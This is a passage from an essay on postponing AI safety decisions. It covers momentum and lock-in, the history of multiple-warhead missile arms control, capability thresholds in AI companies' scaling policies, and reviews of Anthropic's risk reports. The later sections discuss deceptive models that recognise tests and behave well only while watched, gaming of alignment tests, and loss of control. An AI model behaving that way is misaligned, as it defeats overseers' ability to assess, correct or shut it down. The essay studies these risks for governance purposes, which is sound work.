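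Kapoor and Narayanan draw a calmer conclusion from the same law. They doubt that progress on narrow, checkable tasks will lead to explosive progress in AI generally. If AI development also depends on open-ended research, which agents do badly, then the weakness that makes them poor safety researchers also delays the more powerful systems that people worry about. This is a good reason to expect more time before AI can build its successors unaided. It is less reassuring about hacking, because a model can be dangerous there without being good at research.

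If AI makes safety research 1.8 times as fast, a six-month pause in training would allow as much safety research as almost eleven months at the old speed. The case for saving a pause until later is therefore stronger than it was in 2023, when models could do little research. But a late pause would come when the models were most valuable to the companies that would have to stop, and those companies would have to devote the time and computing power to safety.

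The experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that companies might not provide the computing power they promise for safety research. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides computing power between AI development and safety research, though it warns that the share is a poor measure of effort because safety work usually needs less. Publishing such figures regularly would at least help outsiders notice if a company neglected a promise like OpenAI's.

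### Problems that cannot wait for AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider challenges beyond alignment. They argue that AI which speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. They expect very fast progress even if AI never improves itself and companies stop adding computing power, as long as AI can take over from human researchers. The challenges they list include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. They argue that people cannot always delegate these challenges to future AI systems, so some preparation has to happen now.

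Whether a problem can wait for more capable AI depends on whether the decision will still be open when that AI arrives. Questions about how to spend new wealth, or how to govern places that nobody can reach yet, can mostly wait, as long as nobody settles them by force in the meantime. Preventing autocracy is different, because a group that seized power with the help of AI would also control the AI that might have advised everyone else on how to stop it. Defences against a new weapon have to be ready when the weapon is. If they take years to build, they may still come too late, even if AI can design them quickly. The moral status of digital beings can only partly wait, because AI might well help to answer the philosophical question, but companies could create such beings in large numbers before it does.

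Waiting can also make an agreement impossible. Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* challenges the common view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until they know much more about the world after an intelligence explosion. Some deals that would benefit everyone depend on shared uncertainty. Two countries that each fear losing a race for resources in space might agree today to share them. Once one is clearly ahead, it has little reason to sign. Better information never hurts someone who decides alone, as in the forest example, but it can prevent a bargain. Similarly, nobody could buy fire insurance if everyone already knew which houses would burn.

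Leaving a problem to more capable AI still requires some preparation now. In the study of alignment faults, people had to choose and check the tests for each fault before the agents could start. As Chen and colleagues point out, agents have nothing to improve against without a test, and some faults have no test because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models. Anyone who plans to leave alignment to later models therefore has to find those faults and work out how to measure them first.

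## How a postponed choice gets settled by default

Even a safety measure that is ready on time is useless if nobody is free to carry it out. The chance that someone will be free to act is the last of the three that make up the revisit probability, and it tends to shrink while a decision stays open. People invest in the activity, come to depend on it, compete over it and build careers on it, and each of these makes it harder to stop later. These pressures, together called momentum, can settle a question without anyone breaking a promise or deciding that the activity should continue for good.

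### What builds momentum

Money already spent changes the right answer even for people who reason perfectly. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, will earn 120 and will do 50 worth of damage. Before construction, the net value is −30, so a regulator should refuse. After construction, the 100 is gone whether or not the plant runs. Running it yields a net 70 and closing it yields nothing, so a regulator who postponed the decision until then should let it run, even though the damage is the same.

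Widespread use adds to this effect. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur modelled two technologies that improve as more people adopt them, because users gain experience and other firms make compatible products. Each new adopter picks whichever technology offers them more at the time. A chance run of early adopters can put one so far ahead that everyone afterwards picks it, including people who would otherwise have preferred its rival. The winner may be the worse technology in the long run. When a decision is postponed, the safer alternative may therefore fall further behind each year.

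Organisations also grow around a technology and then need work for their staff and equipment. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, called this technological momentum. One of his examples was the German chemical firm BASF, whose engineers had mastered making ammonia from hydrogen under high pressure. After the First World War the company had the plant and the specialists but less demand, so it used them to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete on price, and in 1933 IG Farben, the group that BASF had merged into, obtained a price guarantee from the Nazi government. This momentum narrows later choices partly because the people who know most about the technology, and whom any government would consult, depend on it for their jobs.

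One country or company can prevent the danger from a new move by holding back, but once rivals have copied the move, preventing the danger requires an agreement. The side that is behind will usually resist a freeze that keeps it behind.

Stopping an AI system early mostly hurts its developers. Once other organizations depend on the system, stopping it also hurts them, as with a hospital that has dropped its old procedure and let go of the staff who knew it. The hospital can tell a minister exactly what it would lose, but the people a shutdown would protect often don't know that they would benefit.

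Rules can also lose their effect without anyone changing them. The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, called this policy drift. A minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year that prices rise, so employers who want a lower one can block increases without having to win a vote to cut it. A safety limit written for today's technology can drift in the same way, and those who benefit from an outdated limit need only prevent an update.

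### Promises that stop being worth keeping

An actor may also have reason to abandon its own plan even when outside pressures are weak. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a plan can be the best one when an actor makes it but no longer the best one for the same actor when it falls due. Economists call this time inconsistency. It can occur even if the actor foresaw everything and learned nothing new in the meantime.

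One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams to protect them. But if people build anyway, protecting the houses becomes the better policy. People can work this out in advance, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

A company's promise to stop training at some level of danger has the same structure. The company gains trust when it makes the promise and gives up little. By the time it is due to stop, it already has that trust, and stopping would mean giving up a finished or nearly finished model. Investors who expect the company to carry on will fund larger data centres, which gives the company even more to lose by stopping, so their doubts about the promise can make the company more likely to break it.

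### The multiple-warhead missile

Most of these mechanisms played a part in the history of the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme in 1965. Its main justification was that extra warheads could overwhelm the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defence that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing. Critics worried that once both sides had MIRVs, a single accurate missile might destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which would give each side a reason to fire first in a crisis.

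The United States first flight-tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives. Arms talks were supposed to start that autumn, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia prevented that. Richard Nixon's new administration didn't open them until November 1969, and testing continued in the meantime.

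The Pentagon offered a version of "later". Its research chief, John Foster, argued that if the Soviets turned out not to be trying to protect their cities, MIRV "could become the subject of proper negotiations", in a passage that Krepon quotes in *Why MIRV?*

The decision on whether to halt MIRVs had a visible deadline, which is unusual for a postponed decision. The United States and the Soviet Union could each watch the other's flight tests from a distance, but neither could count the warheads inside a missile in its silo. Once one side had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, the other would have to assume that it was deploying them. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) called this the "point of no return". The report found no firm evidence in October 1969 that either side had reached it. But the chance to halt MIRVs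 was "fast slipping away", as the American tests were due to end in June 1970.

By then 113 members of the House had sponsored resolutions calling for a moratorium on testing. The subcommittee also wanted a freeze, but advised against a resolution because it thought the arms talks were a better place to settle the matter. So even people who had seen the deadline and wanted to meet it left the question to talks that produced no detailed proposals until April 1970.

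Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to offer Moscow a general freeze called "Stop Where We Are", but Nixon forbade it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed even a temporary halt to testing. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, warned in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that a test ban could "foreclose the ability to develop hedges" against cheating. The chiefs wanted to keep the option of having the weapon, while Smith wanted to keep the option of a world without it. The United States could have resumed testing after a moratorium, but it could not undo a completed test programme.

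In April 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on the work it could most easily do without on MIRVs, missiles that carry several separately targeted warheads. The Americans, who had nearly finished testing, offered to ban tests and deployment but not production, while the Soviets, who had not begun testing, offered to ban production and deployment but not tests. The Americans also demanded on-site inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. Kieninger concludes that the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and to be rejected by Moscow. That June, John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon he doubted that a ban could be negotiated later if it was separated from the rest of the package. The United States finished its tests that summer and deployed its first MIRVed missile, the Minuteman III, the same year.

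The agreements of May 1972 restricted each country to two ABM sites and capped the number of missile launchers, but they left MIRVs unlimited. The ABM treaty came close to meeting Foster's condition, since it left most Soviet cities undefended. By then, however, the administration no longer wanted to act on that condition, because it had found another use for MIRVs. The agreement on launchers allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based missiles and the United States only 1,054, and American officials relied on extra warheads to make up the difference. One of them counted about 5,900 American warheads to 3,700 Soviet ones.

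The American lead did not last, as the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet archives to reconstruct the buildup. The Soviets were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force, and by 1978–79 they had almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles carrying more than 3,000 warheads. Their total number of land-based missiles stayed at about 1,400 from 1976 onwards. This is policy drift in a treaty, because both sides could obey a limit on launchers while the number of warheads multiplied.

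Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, tried to reopen the question in May 1973. He asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States as the only country with them. Brezhnev refused. In private Kissinger called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two governments agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each, enough for many thousands of warheads.

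On 3 December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had given more thought in 1969 and 1970 to "the implications of a MIRVed world". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) describes this as the closest he came to second-guessing his record on arms control. It is hard to believe that the mistake was a failure of foresight, as his remark implies. In 1969 the government's arms control agency had predicted that the Soviets could put eight warheads on each of their largest missiles by 1978, and they did so in 1974. In July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum about the danger to American missiles once the Soviets followed. People had noticed the problem and Smith had drafted a response, but Nixon was unwilling to use it.

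Kissinger's other explanation holds up somewhat better. In *A New Approach to Arms Control* (Time, 1983), he wrote that the administration had doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. Podvig's figures largely support this. By 1991 the Soviet force had only just reached the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier. In the meantime, MIRVs did harm mostly through fear and expense, as Americans who believed in a "window of vulnerability" built new missiles to close it.

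In January 1993, the United States and Russia finally signed the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START II), which banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM treaty. When Krepon, Wheeler and Mason (2016) published *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, land-based MIRVs still carried most of Russia's strategic warheads and China had begun to deploy its own.

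START II shows that the "point of no return" was not absolute. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, had already called it a myth that the time for a ban was past, and argued that a ban on land-based MIRVs was still practical. Negotiators agreed to such a ban in 1993, but only after the Cold War had ended and both countries had accepted on-site inspections.

### Whether Moscow would have agreed

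The delay may have made no difference if the Soviet Union would have refused a ban on MIRVs anyway. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban them "a truly fateful decision", but he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced a ban through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016).

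The known record of Soviet decisions gives Hyland some support. Moscow had rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964, when it was far behind, and in 1969 it approved the development of a MIRVed heavy missile. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, in a chapter of the volume by Krepon and colleagues, describe how two design bureaus competed to build a lighter one. The government meant to pick a winner, but each bureau had patrons near the top, so it deployed both missiles. Given that pressure, it might well have struggled to reject both. Podvig also finds that the build-up came more from the military industry's inertia than from any plan for superiority.

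Kissinger claimed in his 1983 essay that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled instead that the Americans had attached a condition they knew Moscow could not accept. In his account, which Arms Control Wonk quotes, Kissinger joked that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something that only the Americans had.

Kieninger concedes that nobody knows how Moscow would have answered Smith's proposal. Moscow's counter-offer of April 1970 suggests that it wanted to catch up on testing first, so a ban was probably less likely than its American supporters believed. Even so, Washington would have lost little by proposing a ban in 1969, and by 1974 it had almost nothing left to offer in exchange.

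The two countries also seem to have built up momentum in different ways. Parts of the US Air Force initially disliked MIRVs because they preferred fewer, larger warheads. Civilians in the Pentagon won them over, partly by agreeing to fund a bigger warhead. In another chapter of the same volume, Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that successive presidents pursued these capabilities mainly because they feared that allies and the Soviets would take restraint for weakness. If they are right, rivalry mattered most in Washington, while weapons makers' interests mattered more in Moscow.

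### Momentum in AI

AI has acquired several of these sources of momentum. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of American wealth depended on the same shares. "Tied to AI" is a loose category, but the figures suggest that a halt would now hurt many savers who have no other connection to the industry, and that they would complain to elected officials. In 2023, a halt would mainly have hurt a few companies and their backers.

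Developers depend on their own products too. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. If a safety problem forced the company to withdraw its best models, the engineers trying to fix the problem would work more slowly.

Rivalry is the reason leaders give most openly for carrying on. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Anthropic also cited competition when it revised its scaling policy that year. The MIRV talks suggest that such claims should be tested. Washington never seriously offered Moscow a freeze, so it never found out whether Moscow would have accepted one.

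In those talks, the Soviets refused a freeze when they were far behind, and the Americans lost interest in one when they were clearly ahead. If Chinese and American developers behave similarly, an agreement will be easiest to reach when neither side has a large lead. Axios reports that freely downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap, which makes American officials more anxious about slowing down but may make China more willing to agree to it.

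Policy drift requires only that legislators fail to act. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused OpenAI of working in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits while its own leaders were calling for restraint. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require. Voluntary safeguards may be good, but a company can drop them when they become expensive.

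In one respect, AI has less momentum than missiles did. A MIRVed missile can sit in its silo for decades without anyone making a new decision. AI chips go out of date within several years, and each new model requires another expensive training run, so developers repeatedly reach points where much of the money is still unspent. A government could stop further growth at one of those points for much less than it would cost to shut down systems already in use. OpenAI's two-week hold in August was a small example.

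### When waiting costs little

During the same arms talks, the two governments kept open the choice of whether to limit ABM defences, and postponing it did little harm. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of prohibiting the Safeguard ABM system, for which Nixon planned twelve sites. Less than three years later, he signed a treaty that allowed each country two sites.

Several things kept missile defence from gaining much momentum. Building a site took years and required large radars that were hard to hide, so neither side could suddenly get far ahead. Missile defence was also expensive, and many experts doubted that it would work, while nobody doubted that MIRVs would. According to Arms Control Wonk, the Pentagon was "passionate" about MIRVs and lukewarm about missile defence. The Soviets wanted to avoid a costly race in defences. By 1972 few people on either side had much to lose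 from limiting them.

Waiting also does little harm if the activity stops in the meantime, because no industry can grow up around it. Waiting does more harm if the problem grows by itself, as nuclear waste does while reactors run and governments look for somewhere to put it.

Momentum can also grow in jumps, as it did with MIRVs. Between 1964 and 1968, postponing a ban probably did little harm, since neither side had tested the weapon and the Soviets wanted to catch up in missile numbers before negotiating. Waiting may even have improved the chances of a deal. But a few months of delay between autumn 1969 and summer 1970 made a ban far harder to obtain. The House subcommittee could foresee this because the Pentagon had a test schedule with an end date. AI developers have no such schedule, so they have to judge how close the next jump is by measuring what their models can do.

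## Capability thresholds and the difficulty of telling when one is crossed

AI companies can't predict when a model will become dangerous, so the if-then commitments in their scaling policies take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability rather than on a set date. Holden Karnofsky explained this reasoning in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published such policies.

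### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment has five parts. It starts with a threat model, which describes how AI could cause a particular harm. The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability that would make that harm a serious possibility. Developers then need a test for that ability, safeguards to match it, and someone to decide whether a model has the ability.

In Karnofsky's main example, a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing far more people to make them. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting that advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because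 a thief could undo the model's training to refuse such requests. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the threshold is near.

Karnofsky argued that such a promise would reduce the risk without burdening models that lack the ability. It could also appeal to people who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them soon would also expect serious safeguards soon, while the others would expect to pay for little beyond testing. In the meantime, companies could plan their research and hiring around the safeguards they would need.

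An agreement to postpone a safety decision until a model crosses a capability threshold works only if both groups would accept the same evidence that the model has crossed it. Otherwise, they will resume their disagreement later by arguing about the tests.

### What the tests can rule out

The most convincing test of Karnofsky's threshold would be to have ordinary people try to make and release a weapon using a model and basic equipment, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless substitute, though such studies are slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert act as a future model, see where novices need help, and turn the conversations into automated questions. The cheapest option is to quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which is what most developers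 relied on in 2024.

Answering questions about weapons is much easier than guiding someone through making one, so a model that fails a quiz on the subject is probably not dangerous. Quizzes were useful while models failed them, but passing one does not show that a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model is over the threshold, and suppose every model over the threshold would pass the quiz, along with 90 percent of the others. A fail would lower the estimate to zero, while a pass would raise it only to 11 percent.

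Even when a model fails a capability test, the result is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed, since it may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. Developers could estimate one by adding a margin for what better testing might have revealed, but the critique found no such margin in OpenAI's framework.

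To prepare for models that pass the easy tests, Karnofsky (2024) proposed in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that each threshold be paired with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making one. A model could pass and still pose little danger, because a controlled test differs from the real world, but no practical test would remain that could show this. He thought developers should then assume a strong possibility of danger and accept the burden of the safeguards. The limit eval would also guide the design of tests that are easier to run, because a model that can't do something the limit eval requires would fail the limit eval too.

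Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences before the losses grew that large. He also left out dangers that developers could remove quickly and cheaply, since they can deal with those as soon as they suspect them. That left six abilities:

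- helping an amateur make a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources make far more damaging ones
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening such a state's hacking operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
- automating or dramatically speeding up AI research

He called the list a sketch and expected further analysis to change it. But he argued that since companies weren't waiting for a consensus before building larger models, they shouldn't wait for one before committing to safeguards.

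### How companies define their thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and finds that capability thresholds are a shared feature of their policies. Two of the most detailed recent documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion to its Preparedness Framework. The two companies fill in the five parts in similar ways for chemical and biological weapons.

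| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | People with basic technical training make and use a catastrophic weapon | People with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Threshold | The model can "significantly help" them | The model gives them "meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021 |
| Test | Not fixed in advance | Quick automated tests, backed by experts and more expensive outside studies |
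| Safeguards | Filters on what the model will answer, checks on trusted users, rewards for finding weaknesses, protection of the weights | Measures that bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |

Each threshold depends on one vague word, "significantly" or "meaningful". According to the critique of OpenAI's 2025 framework, which used the same wording, a model might have to enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them to meet the threshold. If a million novices tried, that would mean a hundred successes or a million. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

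Anthropic comes closest to setting a numerical threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if better hardware and algorithms together normally increase effective computing power ninefold each year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold.

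Even with a number, the threshold is hard to apply, because someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. METR's autumn estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the speed had doubled, and it did not measure exactly what the policy describes. A change of pace also becomes visible only after some of the progress has happened. At the doubled rate, a company that watched for six months before deciding would already have made a normal year's progress. Anthropic partly avoids this delay by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

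OpenAI's lower threshold for self-improvement, as the critique quotes it, is a model whose effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". That effect is hard to measure because OpenAI has never hired thousands of such assistants and recorded how much faster the research went.

Google DeepMind has tried to get earlier warnings by adding "tracked capability levels" below the critical ones in the April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Under *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches a tracked level prompts an assessment and proportionate safeguards when the risk is significant but not yet critical. This gives the company more time to respond, but it now has to judge two boundaries for some dangers.

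The responses to the most dangerous levels are the least developed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, but the critique found that the 2025 version did not specify them. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that a model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. For loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, OpenAI describes most of its risk tiers as exploratory.

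Anthropic describes what developers should be able to show once AI can automate research. For example, they should have a strong argument that even a company's own chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

Outsiders have a limited role in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if it has itself concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated research and it has withheld important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review before Anthropic reaches that conclusion, and the company has invited reviews that its policy did not require.

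### The evidence on biological weapons

The biological threshold was Anthropic's first serious trial of this approach. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that a given model posed little risk, but the test results were also not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

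Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". To try to resolve the ambiguity, the company supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people work with real biological materials. Karnofsky had ranked this kind of slow, expensive evidence above quizzes. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

A slow trial can still be informative about newer models, but mainly if it finds danger. If an older model helps novices a great deal, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably will too, but the successor might help them even if the older model doesn't. Quick tests can rule out danger in a weak model but can't show that a strong one is dangerous. If a model scores well on the quick tests and is newer than the last completed trial, it can therefore remain unclear whether it is dangerous. Faster trials or slower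 releases would reduce this problem.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third in its numbered sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. These safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft of the model weights. The company describes this as a precaution, because it was substantially uncertain whether its models had crossed the relevant thresholds. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

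Acting on suspicion makes sense when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they would prevent. If there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, effective safeguards are worth having as long as they cost less than a tenth of the harm a dangerous model would cause. Anthropic found that it could put ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own at a reasonable cost. Halting training would cost far more, so a company under commercial pressure would have a much stronger reason to insist on certainty before acting.

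The precaution dealt with Anthropic's own models but did little to change what others did. The company had hoped that reaching an important threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act too. Because the company was itself uncertain, its evidence justified a filter on its own products but was too thin to convince everyone else that they needed one. Some companies did adopt similar classifiers, and governments began to require published safety frameworks, but federal action on safety in the United States was still slow.

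Safeguards can also have gaps that nobody notices. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the report. A company that acts when it suspects a threshold has been crossed still has to check that its safeguards are working.

### Whether anyone would detect a higher risk

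Misalignment is harder to test for than skill at biology, because a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. METR (2026) raised this problem in a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the results. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested to METR that it might have missed more. Another METR review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

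Anthropic itself became less confident over the following months. In its August report, it raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

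In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

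Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their findings or vetoed publication but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their work.

Doubt about a company's assessment methods matters more than agreement about the risk. Suppose a reader puts the chance of high risk at 10 percent before seeing the company's assessment, and the methods correctly give a "low" result in 95 percent of low-risk cases. If they also give a "low" result in 60 percent of high-risk cases, that result should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 7 percent. If they do so in just 10 percent of high-risk cases, it should reduce the estimate to about 1 percent. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how often the methods miss high risk, because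 no one has a set of models known to be dangerously misaligned to test them on.

Because the reassurance relies on limited abilities, it will also weaken as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the same July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had shared extensive private data for this review, so better access for outsiders did not remove the ambiguity.

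In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence, because nobody can develop common standards from judgements that outsiders can't examine.

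### Whether the thresholds drift

Some critics suspect that companies will keep finding reasons why their latest model hasn't quite crossed a threshold. One critic suggests imagining the commitments a careful person would have written in 2020. An obvious commitment would have been to pause if AI seemed to deceive people or fake good behaviour. Models have since done such things or come close, so the critic thinks companies should honour the commitments they would have made then, and pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed. On this view, developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't strictly met every condition.

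Writing down today what a careful person might have committed to in 2020 is a useful check on how far people have adjusted to things that would once have alarmed them. But in hindsight it is easy to choose the warning signs that models have since reached and forget the ones that proved harmless. A commitment written this way also doesn't show that a company broke a promise.

A more charitable explanation is that the early thresholds were poor guesses. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that companies had published theirs without explaining how they chose them, and that most had labelled their policies as early or exploratory. Anthropic now says that its preset levels proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February 2026 revision, the AI governance research group GovAI argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't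 follow. But it worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons between its February and August risk reports. A company might revise its thresholds this often because it is learning quickly or because it is avoiding them, and the record doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Outsiders can compare the versions, because Anthropic publishes each one and records the changes. A revision is easier to trust if it is made well before any model comes near the threshold than if it is made just as a model reaches it.

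Companies have compared new models to a fixed baseline so that a series of small increases in capability doesn't go unnoticed. Suppose each new model makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before. No model would look like a large step over its predecessor, but after five generations a novice would be about 3.7 times as likely to succeed as at the start. OpenAI compares its models' help with weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons relative to a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023.

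Both companies are also moving towards a requirement that developers argue that a model is safe, instead of waiting for a test to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic now builds its recommendations for the industry around such arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a "safety case", the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration. Under a requirement to argue for safety, ambiguous evidence would count against going ahead. Someone would still have to judge whether the argument was good enough, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what that means.

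OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers show adequate safeguards at a series of shared thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the company hasn't specified where the threshold would lie or how a developer would pass. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to place models relative to the thresholds. Companies could measure perplexity far more precisely than how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. But developers can't tell from a perplexity score which dangerous things a model can do, so they would still need the harder tests to set the thresholds.

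## Anthropic's undefined safety levels and the 2026 revision

In September 2023, Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI safety levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Even the strictest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, but Anthropic needed rules for AI systems that nobody had built, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore defined ASL-2 for its models of the time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. It left the later levels undefined, but committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

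### How the promise to define ASL-4 changed

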